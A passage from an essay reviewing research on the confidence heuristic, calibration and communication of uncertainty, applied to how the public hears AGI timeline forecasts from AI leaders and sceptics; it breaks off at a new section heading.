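The format of public appearances also encourages short, definite answers. At Davos, Amodei and Hassabis appeared together in a session called "The Day After AGI", a title that presupposes AGI will arrive. On the World Economic Forum podcast that followed, the host introduced them as "two of the smartest human minds", and the journalist who had chaired the session said it was like chairing the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. A guest asked when AGI will arrive has perhaps ten seconds to reply, and "two to three years" fits in that time. Most guests seem to think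 they would lose the audience if they listed probabilities for different dates, including one for "never".

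## Are people who sound certain believed more?

People tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. A guest who answers "two to three years" without giving probabilities is counting on audiences to prefer a speaker who sounds sure. The habit is often reasonable, because someone who says "the shop closes at six" usually knows more than someone who says "six, I think". *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) describes experiments in which two people discussed a question and one of them had stronger evidence. The better-informed partner was the first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as the other, so speaking first was a fair clue to knowledge. But people who spoke first also tended to persuade their partners when their own evidence was weak. The pattern was much the same in typed messages as face to face.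 This suggests that words matter more than voice or gestures, so a newspaper quotation may persuade people about as well as a television interview.

The main rival to this account is the calibration hypothesis. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, argue that listeners presume a stranger's confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match. Both accounts predict that people will believe a confident stranger over a hesitant one, but their predictions differ when both strangers turn out to be wrong. People who simply follow confidence should still favor the confident stranger, while people who care about calibration should now trust the hesitant one more. Testing this requires scripted speakers, because confident people often do know more, so a listener who believes them may be responding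 to their knowledge rather than their confidence.

### Stock advisers and witnesses

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that the overconfident adviser always leaned the same way as the calibrated one but added 15 percentage points, for example saying 80% instead of 65%. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the extra confidence also affected how many correct calls they remembered, although both advisers had made the same number.

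Their preference is easier to understand if they judged the advisers one stock at a time. Suppose a stock has a 65% chance of rising. If it rises, the Brier penalty is 0.04 for the adviser who said 80% and about 0.12 for the one who said 65%. If it falls, the penalties are 0.64 and about 0.42. The overconfident adviser therefore scores better on 65 out of 100 such stocks but has a slightly worse average penalty, 0.25 against 0.23. The advisers were right on 18 of the 24 stocks, so a student who compared them stock by stock would have chosen the overconfident one 18 times.

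*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that confidence can make a witness less credible once the witness is shown to be wrong. Jarrett (2007) describes its two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions the witness also made an error, claiming that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible if there was no error and less credible if there was one. Only about a dozen students read each of the four versions, but the second experiment had a similar result. In that one, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident,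 and at first they found the confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident, and they now found the hesitant witness more credible.

Tenney and her colleagues later found that a confident witness could regain credibility after a reasonable mistake. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports an online replication with 108 people and a new experiment with 109 others in which the witnesses were right by luck. Participants read statements from a confident witness and a hesitant one, who identified the same passenger in a car. They then learned whether the witnesses were right, and finally how good their evidence had been. In the replication, the witnesses were wrong because the passenger had an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the new experiment they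 were right, but camera footage showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face. The table gives the share who believed the confident witness over the hesitant one.

| What participants knew | Witnesses wrong, good evidence | Witnesses right, poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two statements | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the witnesses were right | 22% | 74% |
| How good their evidence was | 63% | 49% |

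On a credibility scale from 1 to 6, the rating of the confident witness with good evidence fell from 4.38 to 2.67, then recovered only to 4.07, whereas in the original study it had recovered fully. The confident witness with poor evidence ended up at 3.43, below the hesitant witness's 3.94, even though he had identified the right man. The hesitant witness's rating barely moved in either experiment. Participants seem to have judged whether the witness's confidence was justified, using the outcome as only one clue.

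### When listeners can't check

The students with the stock advisers saw how the stocks had done, so it is puzzling that overconfidence still helped the advisers. Sah and colleagues suspected that the effect of overconfidence depended on how easily people could judge an adviser's record. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate other people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with prizes for accuracy. Each participant got written advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and was either about 95% or about 30% confident in it. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one.

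Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. A sure adviser who had been right scored 4.00, and an unsure one who had been right scored 3.67. An unsure adviser who had been wrong scored 2.84, and a sure one who had been wrong came last with 2.23, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. Sah and colleagues also measured how far people followed the advice:

influence = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

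Advisers' confidence made no reliable difference to their influence, but accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, with scores of 0.84 and 0.54. The score measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the adviser's. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 164 has moved 70% of the way, which gives a score of 0.7.

In a further study with 377 people, some learned after every photograph how accurate the adviser had been, and others never did. The rest could buy this information each time for one lottery ticket, half the maximum they could win per photograph. The table shows how far people in each group moved towards the adviser's estimate.

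| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Adviser about 95% confident | Adviser about 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The gap in the top row could easily be chance, but the other two are too large for that. When people couldn't check the adviser, or had to pay to check, they followed the confident one whether the advice was good or bad. They were also less likely to check a confident adviser, with 35% buying information at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. People who never bought any moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser's advice, but only 0.42 of the way towards an unsure adviser's. Among those who did buy, confidence made no difference, but they had chosen to buy, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

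Participants' credibility ratings of an adviser also did not match how closely they followed the advice. Those who got no information rated the confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54, while those who had seen the adviser's record rated it at 4.41. Yet both groups followed the advice about equally. People can doubt a speaker and still adopt the speaker's estimate, particularly when it is the only one available. Polls that ask whether people trust AI company leaders could therefore understate how much the leaders' forecast dates shape what people expect.

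Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons why Price and Stone's students kept preferring the overconfident adviser. The students didn't appear to have money at stake, so they may have paid less attention to the advisers' record. The two stock advisers' confidence also differed by only 15 points, compared with about 65 in the photograph study, and listeners may not notice a mild exaggeration. If so, a forecaster gains most by overstating their confidence slightly.

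Frequent feedback doesn't fully stop people from giving too much weight to confidence. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people in two experiments judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. They worked with each adviser for 54 rounds and saw the correct answer after every round. In the experiment where these answers were their only way to learn about the advisers, participants gave more weight to advisers with higher average confidence, whatever their accuracy. They discounted the confidence of advisers who always sounded sure, but much less than an ideal listener would have.

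The harm was small in this case. With an adviser who was no more accurate than they were but 20 points more confident, participants ended up 3 points less accurate than if they had used the advice as well as possible, a gap that could be chance. They lost more by trusting themselves over good advice, falling 12 points short with the most accurate adviser. A second group also trusted themselves too much, even though they saw each adviser's accuracy and average confidence in advance.

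The two sets of results may differ because people saw different kinds of track records. Inaccurate advisers in the photograph study were wrong five times in a row, which is easy to notice. The advisers in the dot task were right a little less than half the time on average, and confidence is harder to judge against a mixed record.

### A confident speaker and certain advice

Interview guests who avoid probabilities may be confusing how sure they sound with how certain their forecast is. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated the two in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In many of the tasks, participants predicted sports results with the help of advice drawn from betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) describes the wording used. Some advisers began with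 "I am not sure, but" so that they would sound unsure. The researchers made the advice itself uncertain by having advisers give the Chicago Cubs a "57 percent chance" of winning, call the Cubs "more likely" to win, or give a range for the total points in a basketball game.

Participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure. But they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice, and when choosing between two advisers they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. They did, however, dislike it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". An AI forecaster who says "there is a 30% chance by the end of 2029" can apparently sound as competent as one who says "2029", but people will probably think less of one who says "I'm not sure, but probably around 2029".

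Ratings only measure opinions of an adviser, so the researchers then tested whether people would act on uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice ...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned more for accurate predictions. Most studies were about upcoming basketball, baseball or American football games, one was about Covid-19 deaths, and one was about the preferences of other people taking a survey. Participants made a prediction, saw one from an adviser or a statistical model, and usually chose which of the two to submit. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points, while others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people who saw the range were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.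 This held whether or not they knew the adviser's record and whether or not the advice was good.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an adviser who claims to know an exact score isn't credible to people who know that sports results are uncertain. A range of scores also lets people see whether their own guess is unreasonable. Neither reason fully applies to AI, because many people who hear a timeline have no guess of their own and may not know how uncertain the subject is, especially if the speaker has called it an engineering problem.

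Ranges for AGI are also much wider than ranges for football. A 75% range usually leaves out the 12.5% at each end. For the invented forecast in the table near the start, that range would begin in early 2028 and have no end date, because 25% of the probability is on "after 2040 or never". Ranges of 75% and 95% worked about equally well in the study of survey preferences, but nobody in these experiments had to respond to a range with no end date.

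*Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (Karmarkar and Tormala, 2010) found that amateurs were more persuasive when they expressed certainty and experts when they expressed doubt. *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and did not find that doubt helped experts. Certainty seemed to help experts too, and overall it raised persuasion by 0.18 standard deviations. That is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the certain review would be more persuaded than a random reader of the uncertain one about 55 times in 100. This fits the finding that people mark down advisers who say they aren't sure, but it doesn't support the idea that a speaker must sound certain to have any influence.

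The effect also depends on the listener. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise in forecasts about finance, products and sport. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert. Forecasters could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence fell. This makes sense because someone who is 90% sure of everything seems unable to tell easy questions from hard ones.

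However, the difference between reflective and less reflective people disappeared when the context suggested that the situation itself was highly certain. Describing AGI as a settled engineering problem supplies that context. If building AGI only requires following a known recipe, a competent engineer would give a confident date, and careful listeners lose their reason for suspicion. No one seems to have tested this with AI, but it would explain how "we know how to build it" could persuade people who would distrust a date alone.

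Evidence is weaker for the framing that is certain about the outcome but open about the date, as in "three years or thirty, but it's coming". Ballard and Lewandowsky reported in 2015 that a climate outcome feels more certain when the uncertainty is about when it will happen rather than whether it will. *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?* (Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2019) reports two failed attempts to replicate the finding, and both original researchers worked on it. The framing may therefore not be especially persuasive.

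### What a listener to an AI timeline can check

Most of these experiments are laboratory games. Participants were usually students or online workers who judged photographs, dots or short written statements for small prizes, and usually learned the answer within seconds or days, if at all. The advisers were strangers with no company, reputation or political side. The studies can show which cue people use when everything else is equal, but not whether a voter who hears a confident timeline still believes it a month later, or whether a minister with a staff of analysts would rely on confidence in the same way.

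Subject to that caution, a listener in 2026 who hears that AGI will arrive by 2029 most resembles the participants who never learned how accurate their adviser was. Sah and colleagues expected confidence to help political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions, like many AI timelines, are often vague, full of conditions and slow to be tested. The photograph study could also check estimates against a bathroom scale, whereas people forecasting AGI can choose their own definition of it. AGI had arrived by Jensen Huang's definition, which a briefly successful app would satisfy, but not by Hassabis's relativity test.

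Listeners can check some of a forecaster's past predictions, but it takes work. To learn that Hassabis's range has moved from "five to ten years" to "two to three", someone has to find old interviews in several outlets and convert each answer into dates. When Sah and colleagues' participants could buy information for one lottery ticket, they did so only 22% of the time, and least often when the adviser sounded sure. Listeners are probably least likely to look up the old interviews of confident forecasters.

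Records of nearer-term forecasts, such as how long a task AI will be able to complete by a given month, give listeners some evidence for judging forecasters. But these records are mixed, like those in the dot experiment, where people kept giving extra weight to confidence after dozens of rounds of feedback.

Feedback about AGI also makes confident denials look better than they are. Suppose one person holds the beliefs in the invented table, with a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and another insists that AGI is impossible before 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, the sceptic appears to have been right. But the first person thought this outcome 90% likely, so it favours the sceptic's view by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, which is almost no evidence. If the table is accurate, the sceptic has a 70% chance of looking right every year until the end of 2029 and gaining a reputation for good judgment.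 AGI could still arrive before 2040 and ruin that reputation, but too late for anyone who had relied on it.

Listeners can ask what a forecaster's date is based on before they know whether it is right. In the experiment, the witness who couldn't have seen the passenger's face lost credibility even though he was right. Gary Marcus challenged Altman's grounds in the same way with his list of unsolved problems. Camera footage settled the matter in the experiment, but experts disagree about how much Marcus's list proves, and a company's best evidence may be private. Listeners will therefore often hear two confident speakers and have no comparable way to decide between them.

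The speaker's interests matter too. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be justified when they share the listener's goals, as on a hiring committee, but leaves the listener open to anyone who fakes confidence to sell something. Listeners have reasons for both trust and caution when a chief executive talks about AI timelines, because the company knows things about its models that outsiders don't but also has investors and customers to win. The same paper warns that on complex subjects, experts may be reluctant to express full confidence while people with a superficial understanding feel sure. In such cases the less knowledgeable person sounds more certain, so listeners no longer have a good reason to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge.

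In the experiments, confident and hesitant speakers get equal space, which rarely happens in public. In Tetlock (2005), *Expert Political Judgment*, a long-running study of expert predictions, experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident and received less public attention. Tetlock thinks overconfidence and attention influence each other, because overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek out attention. Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues (2025), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, lend some support to the idea that ambition plays a part. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that people share science posts less when the posts express uncertainty. People who would trust a careful forecaster as much as a confident one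 may therefore never come across the careful one.

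## Does stating uncertainty cost trust or understanding?

Many scientists, doctors and journalists leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to trust them less for admitting it. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty", and some psychologists argue that openness about it does more harm than good. If they are right, careful AI forecasters already reach fewer people, and the people they do reach will trust them less.

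Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this belief in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming that included a figure from an official report. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numeric range or a verbal hedge, a statement in words that the figure is uncertain. Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the people who wrote the report, from 1 to 7. The wordings below come from the unemployment text, and the scores combine all three topics.

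| Version | Wording | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | "an estimated 1,484,000 people" | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Numeric range | adds "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000" | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal hedge | adds that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number slightly, though that drop could be chance, and it didn't lower trust in the writers. The verbal hedge lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point.

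Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled this result with three more online experiments. On average, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal hedge by 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the plain figure would trust it more than a random reader of the hedged one about 65 times in 100, and more than a random reader of the range about 54 times in 100, where 50 means no difference. Trust in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the hedge and by a negligible 0.03 with the range.

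The hedge also made the figure seem much more uncertain than the range did, although both described the same margin of about 5% either way. Readers who are told only "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess the margin, and they seem to guess a large one. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that a range sounds precise enough that people don't take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

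### Which details of the wording matter

In a second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range. People thought the number was about equally uncertain at every width. Even the widest range went only 10% either side of the figure, and most readers don't know whether that is a lot for an unemployment count.

The third experiment used a much wider range. In a mock news story, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, "range between 17,000 and 215,000". Trust in the number barely changed. It dropped by about half a point when the story gave the range without the central figure, or wrote it as "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but it also didn't make readers think the number was more uncertain. So a forecaster who says "we estimate 2030" probably doesn't convey to most listeners that the date is uncertain.

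The fourth experiment covered a more divisive subject, immigration, with a sample of 1,050 people chosen to match the UK population. Again the verbal hedge lowered trust in the number and the ranges had no reliable effect. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less in every version, but they reacted to uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

For the last experiment, on 15 October 2019, BBC News showed visitors to its website one of three versions of a real story, in which the unemployment rate had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. These readers had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians, so they were less likely than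 other readers to lose trust.

No way of stating uncertainty made people trust the number or its source more in any of the five experiments. Speakers may have a duty to be open about uncertainty, but these results give little reason to expect that openness will earn trust. An honest speaker should perhaps also welcome a small loss of trust in the number. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that unemployment figures might be uncertain are right to rely on them a little less once they know.

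### Forecasts of Covid deaths

All of these figures described the past or the present, and people know that the future is less certain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one of which included a forecast. In May 2020, some of 2,309 British adults read that about 555 people a day had died in the past week. Others read that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week, and some of these also saw a range of 371 to 1,081.

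People saw the forecast as less certain than the current figure but trusted both equally. Giving a range did not measurably reduce trust in either number, while a verbal hedge reduced it by about a third of a point. Neither changed how people saw those who had produced the numbers. The researchers used real figures to avoid misleading people during the pandemic, so the forecast had a much wider range than the current count. This makes it harder to compare trust in the two figures, though the wider range would be expected to lower trust in the forecast.

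In their other experiment, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale. A verbal hedge lowered it by 0.26 points and lowered trust in the source by 0.12. Effects this small are detectable only in very large samples. The results were similar in most of the countries, although the range lowered trust more in South Korea.

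Kerr and colleagues cite a conflicting pandemic experiment, in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number. Its researchers concluded that giving a range comes "at a cost of eroding public confidence". The results might conflict because trust in scientists generally is different from trust in whoever produced one number, but nobody has settled this.

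Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. In 23 of the studies, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The overall result was the same in the seven studies without major methodological flaws. They also criticise the field because the comparison message claimed certainty in some studies and merely left uncertainty out in others, and because most of the speakers were invented.

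An average of zero may also hide opposite reactions. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe older research on environmental health risks in which 25 to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8 to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. People's reactions may depend on what they already believe. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that people resent uncertainty about evidence they already agree with and welcome it about evidence they don't. If so, someone who expects AGI soon would trust Hassabis less for adding a range, while a sceptic would trust him more. The immigration experiment found no such split, so the effect probably depends on the topic or the wording.

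### When experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and found that the effects varied with the kind of uncertainty in the message. Most of the harm to belief and credibility came from messages about disagreement among experts or conflicting evidence, which never had a positive overall effect. Messages that gave ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none. Messages admitting gaps in knowledge, such as "more research is still needed", had mixed results.

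The contrast is weaker in a later paper, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), which pooled 43 articles and found that neither ranges nor expert disagreement reliably reduced credibility. Ranges and disagreement made people slightly less favourable to the claim itself, by 0.15 and 0.12 standard deviations respectively, though the figure for ranges comes from only three studies. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. Gustafson and Rice counted how many experiments found a reliable effect, and many of those experiments had small samples, so the meta-analysis's average effects are probably the better guide. Judging by those averages, no kind of uncertainty seems to do much damage to trust when a scientist mentions it once.

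The public mostly encounters uncertainty about AI as disagreement between experts. Newspapers set Altman against Marcus, or Amodei against LeCun, and readers have to work out the range for themselves. A forecaster who says "experts' estimates run from 2028 to the next century" is also reporting a disagreement, even though it looks like a numeric range. Disagreement gives people a reason to think a claim is wrong, since some experts say it is, whereas a range from one forecaster only makes the claim less exact.

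An agreed statement might not persuade everyone, either. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment on environmental policy in which hearing that more experts backed a policy increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who distrusted them. The distrustful people may have seen near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

### Unknowns that have no range

A range implies that the true value probably lies inside it, but some uncertainties have no such limits. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues tested both kinds of uncertainty in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions* (2019), using a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expected global warming to raise sea levels by about 4 feet over the next hundred years. Some also read that the rise could be as much as 7 feet, and others that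 it could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7.

Giving the full range raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with the single estimate, according to Stanford (2019). Giving only the worst case produced no such gain. Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that she had expected people to accept a range, because nobody believes a weather forecast to the exact degree. Gaertig and Simmons gave a similar reason for their sports results. People may find a single figure for the year 2119 less believable than one for last month's unemployment. That would explain why a range increased trust here but only did no harm in the British experiments.

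Half the respondents then read a second statement, that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Among them, the gain disappeared, and the share with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. The result held across education levels and political parties.

But the statement about storms also introduced a new danger and said that things could only turn out worse than predicted, so some people may have reacted to what sounded like alarmism. Howe and colleagues can't separate that reaction from a dislike of unknowns. If unknowns are the cause, stating the uncertainty in AI timelines would probably cost trust too, because much of what could move the date, such as a missing idea or a war over chip factories, has no known limits.

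Howe advises scientists to highlight uncertainty "that has predictable bounds" and not to overwhelm the public with the rest. That would be poor advice for AI forecasters, even if it would make them more persuasive. A range of dates based on the unstated assumption that current methods will work hides the most important uncertainty, so listeners would trust the forecast more than it deserves. Giving only one end of a range, as Amodei did with "as early as 2026", did not increase trust in the sea-level experiment.

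### Words and odds that readers misjudge

Listeners can trust a forecaster and still misunderstand the forecast. A well-known example involves the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, asked members of the public what probabilities they took IPCC phrases such as "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean. Readers' estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They also varied widely, partly with readers' politics and views on climate change. When the sentence gave the number next to the phrase, estimates were closer to the intended meaning and varied less, whatever the readers' politics. In 2014 Budescu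 and other colleagues reported the same shift towards 50% in most of their samples from 24 countries, and the same benefit from adding numbers.

The IPCC publishes the probabilities its phrases stand for, but Hassabis gave no number when he said AGI was "very likely" within five years. Listeners who interpret his phrase as they do the IPCC's may think he means something much closer to even odds. They would misread confident denials the same way, so a sceptic who means 2% and says "very unlikely before 2040" will leave many people thinking the chance is considerably higher. Speakers may respond by exaggerating, because listeners can't mistake "it will happen" for "maybe".

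Numbers can also mislead people. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied election forecasts, which may give a candidate's expected vote share or chance of winning. People who saw the chance of winning became more certain of the outcome, and many were confused about what the figure meant.

A predicted vote share and the matching chance of winning can look very different for the same race. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points. That is one standard error above the 50% needed to win, which on a bell curve gives about an 84% chance of victory. Readers who mistake the 84% for a vote share will picture a landslide, and even those who understand it as a probability may round it up to a certainty. But part of the increase in certainty is justified, because an 84% favourite does win most of the time, and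 a reader who sees only "52%" may wrongly think the race is a coin toss.

AI forecasts can cause the same kind of confusion, as Brockman's "70 to 80% there" did. A forecaster who says "84% by 2032" may have a central date only a little before 2032 and think the real date could easily be later. Someone who hears only the percentage can't tell how close the central date is to 2032, which is a reason to give the dates as well.

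### When the evidence changes later

Most of these experiments measured trust a minute or two after people read a message, so they don't show whether trust falls later. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) describes the complaint that officials in the pandemic overstated their confidence and lost trust months later, when the evidence shifted.

In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new Covid vaccine had no link to heart muscle inflammation, then learned that new evidence had overturned it. Trust held up better if the authority had mentioned uncertainty at the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports a similar result from an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on vaccines that worked less well than promised. People lost less trust in the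 government representative if the first message had been uncertain, though they lost some either way.

So stating uncertainty reduces trust and understanding little, if at all, and may protect the forecaster's credibility later. That protection seems more relevant to AI than any initial loss, because AI timelines change often. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, a reader who remembered a range had less reason to feel misled than one who remembered "2027". However, both vaccine experiments showed participants the change within a single sitting, and real audiences may have forgotten the caveat by the time a forecast changes.

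### From unemployment figures to AI timelines

*Paper Summary*, from AI Impacts, the group behind Katja Grace's survey, concludes from the British experiments that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for unemployment figures, but applying it to AGI forecasts requires further argument.

The number of unemployed people in the UK last spring has a true value, which statisticians estimate using an agreed definition and survey method. The sample size largely determines their range, so another team using the same method would publish nearly the same one. AI timelines have no such procedure. Forecasters disagree about how to define the milestone, which trend to extend and whether current methods can reach it, so their ranges may not even overlap. Covid forecasts are closer to AI timelines because researchers also had rival models, but the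 definition of a death was clear and the answer came within a week.

The speakers differ too, since participants in most of these studies heard from unnamed officials or scientists with nothing to sell. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for both competence and trustworthiness. Listeners may see a wide range from a statistics office as careful measurement, but the same range from a chief executive as evasion or a way to keep investors interested whatever happens. None of these studies tested that.

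A range for an AI timeline, like a single percentage, also leaves out indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) reports three public health experiments on this kind of uncertainty, with 6,489 people. Telling people that the evidence behind a claim was weak, or of unclear quality, made them trust the claim less and rely on it less in their decisions. Telling them it was strong had about the same effect as saying nothing. People therefore seem to assume that the evidence is good unless told otherwise. If the same is true of AI, people will assume that a company leader who gives a date and a skeptic who says "not for decades" both have good evidence, though they may not.

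The format with the best support is a central estimate followed by a numeric range. For a timeline, the forecaster would also have to define the milestone, say how much probability the range covers and say what happens to the rest. The invented forecaster from the start could put it this way:

- "By AGI I mean AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people."
- "My central estimate is the end of 2032, and I think there's a 65% chance it arrives between 2028 and 2040."
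- "There's a 10% chance it comes sooner, and a 25% chance it comes later or never."

The last line puts a number on an open-ended unknown. Readers may accept it, as they accepted the range for sea level, or it may put them off, as the mention of storm surges did. Sceptics can use the same format with different numbers. The IPCC studies support putting the percentage beside a word such as "likely", whoever uses it.

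The evidence that a range reduces trust less than a verbal hedge does is strong for official statistics, with more than 18,000 people across the two British-led sets of experiments. It is reasonable for forecasts a week ahead, though at least one experiment contradicts it. Applying it to AI timelines is an extrapolation. The ranking will probably hold, because vague wording makes listeners guess whatever the subject, but an honest AI range could reduce trust by more than the tiny amount in these studies. Forecasters who add "low confidence, because I am extrapolating from benchmarks" will probably lose more trust than that. Many timelines rest on thin evidence, so listeners would be right to trust them less.

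## Does an early date change what the public thinks about AI?

Campaigners hope that people who think powerful AI is only a few years away will worry more and demand action sooner, though a person can trust a forecaster and remember the date without wanting anything new from the government. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the head of PauseAI US, a group that wants an indefinite halt to building more powerful AI, argues that most changes in the forecasts shouldn't alter anyone's plans. But the essay grants that a good estimate can be "a tool for outreach", and gives *AI 2027* as the example.

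Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether an early date changes public opinion in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 US adults, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace many workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group got no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how much they worried about losing work, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

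UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports in its abstract that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies tested. When Menon and Zhang pooled the groups that read the three timeline texts and compared them with the group given no timeline, they found more concern about unemployment caused by technology, but no change in policy views.

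Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The same article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. Menon and Zhang's explanation is plausible, but the evidence that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did is weak, because it is only that one group's result was statistically significant and the other two weren't.

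The study could also have missed small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Four equal groups would have had 610 people each, enough to detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, or 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. So an early date probably doesn't change opinion much, but it could shift it by three or four points, which a study this size would usually not detect.

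### Why 2026 may have changed so little

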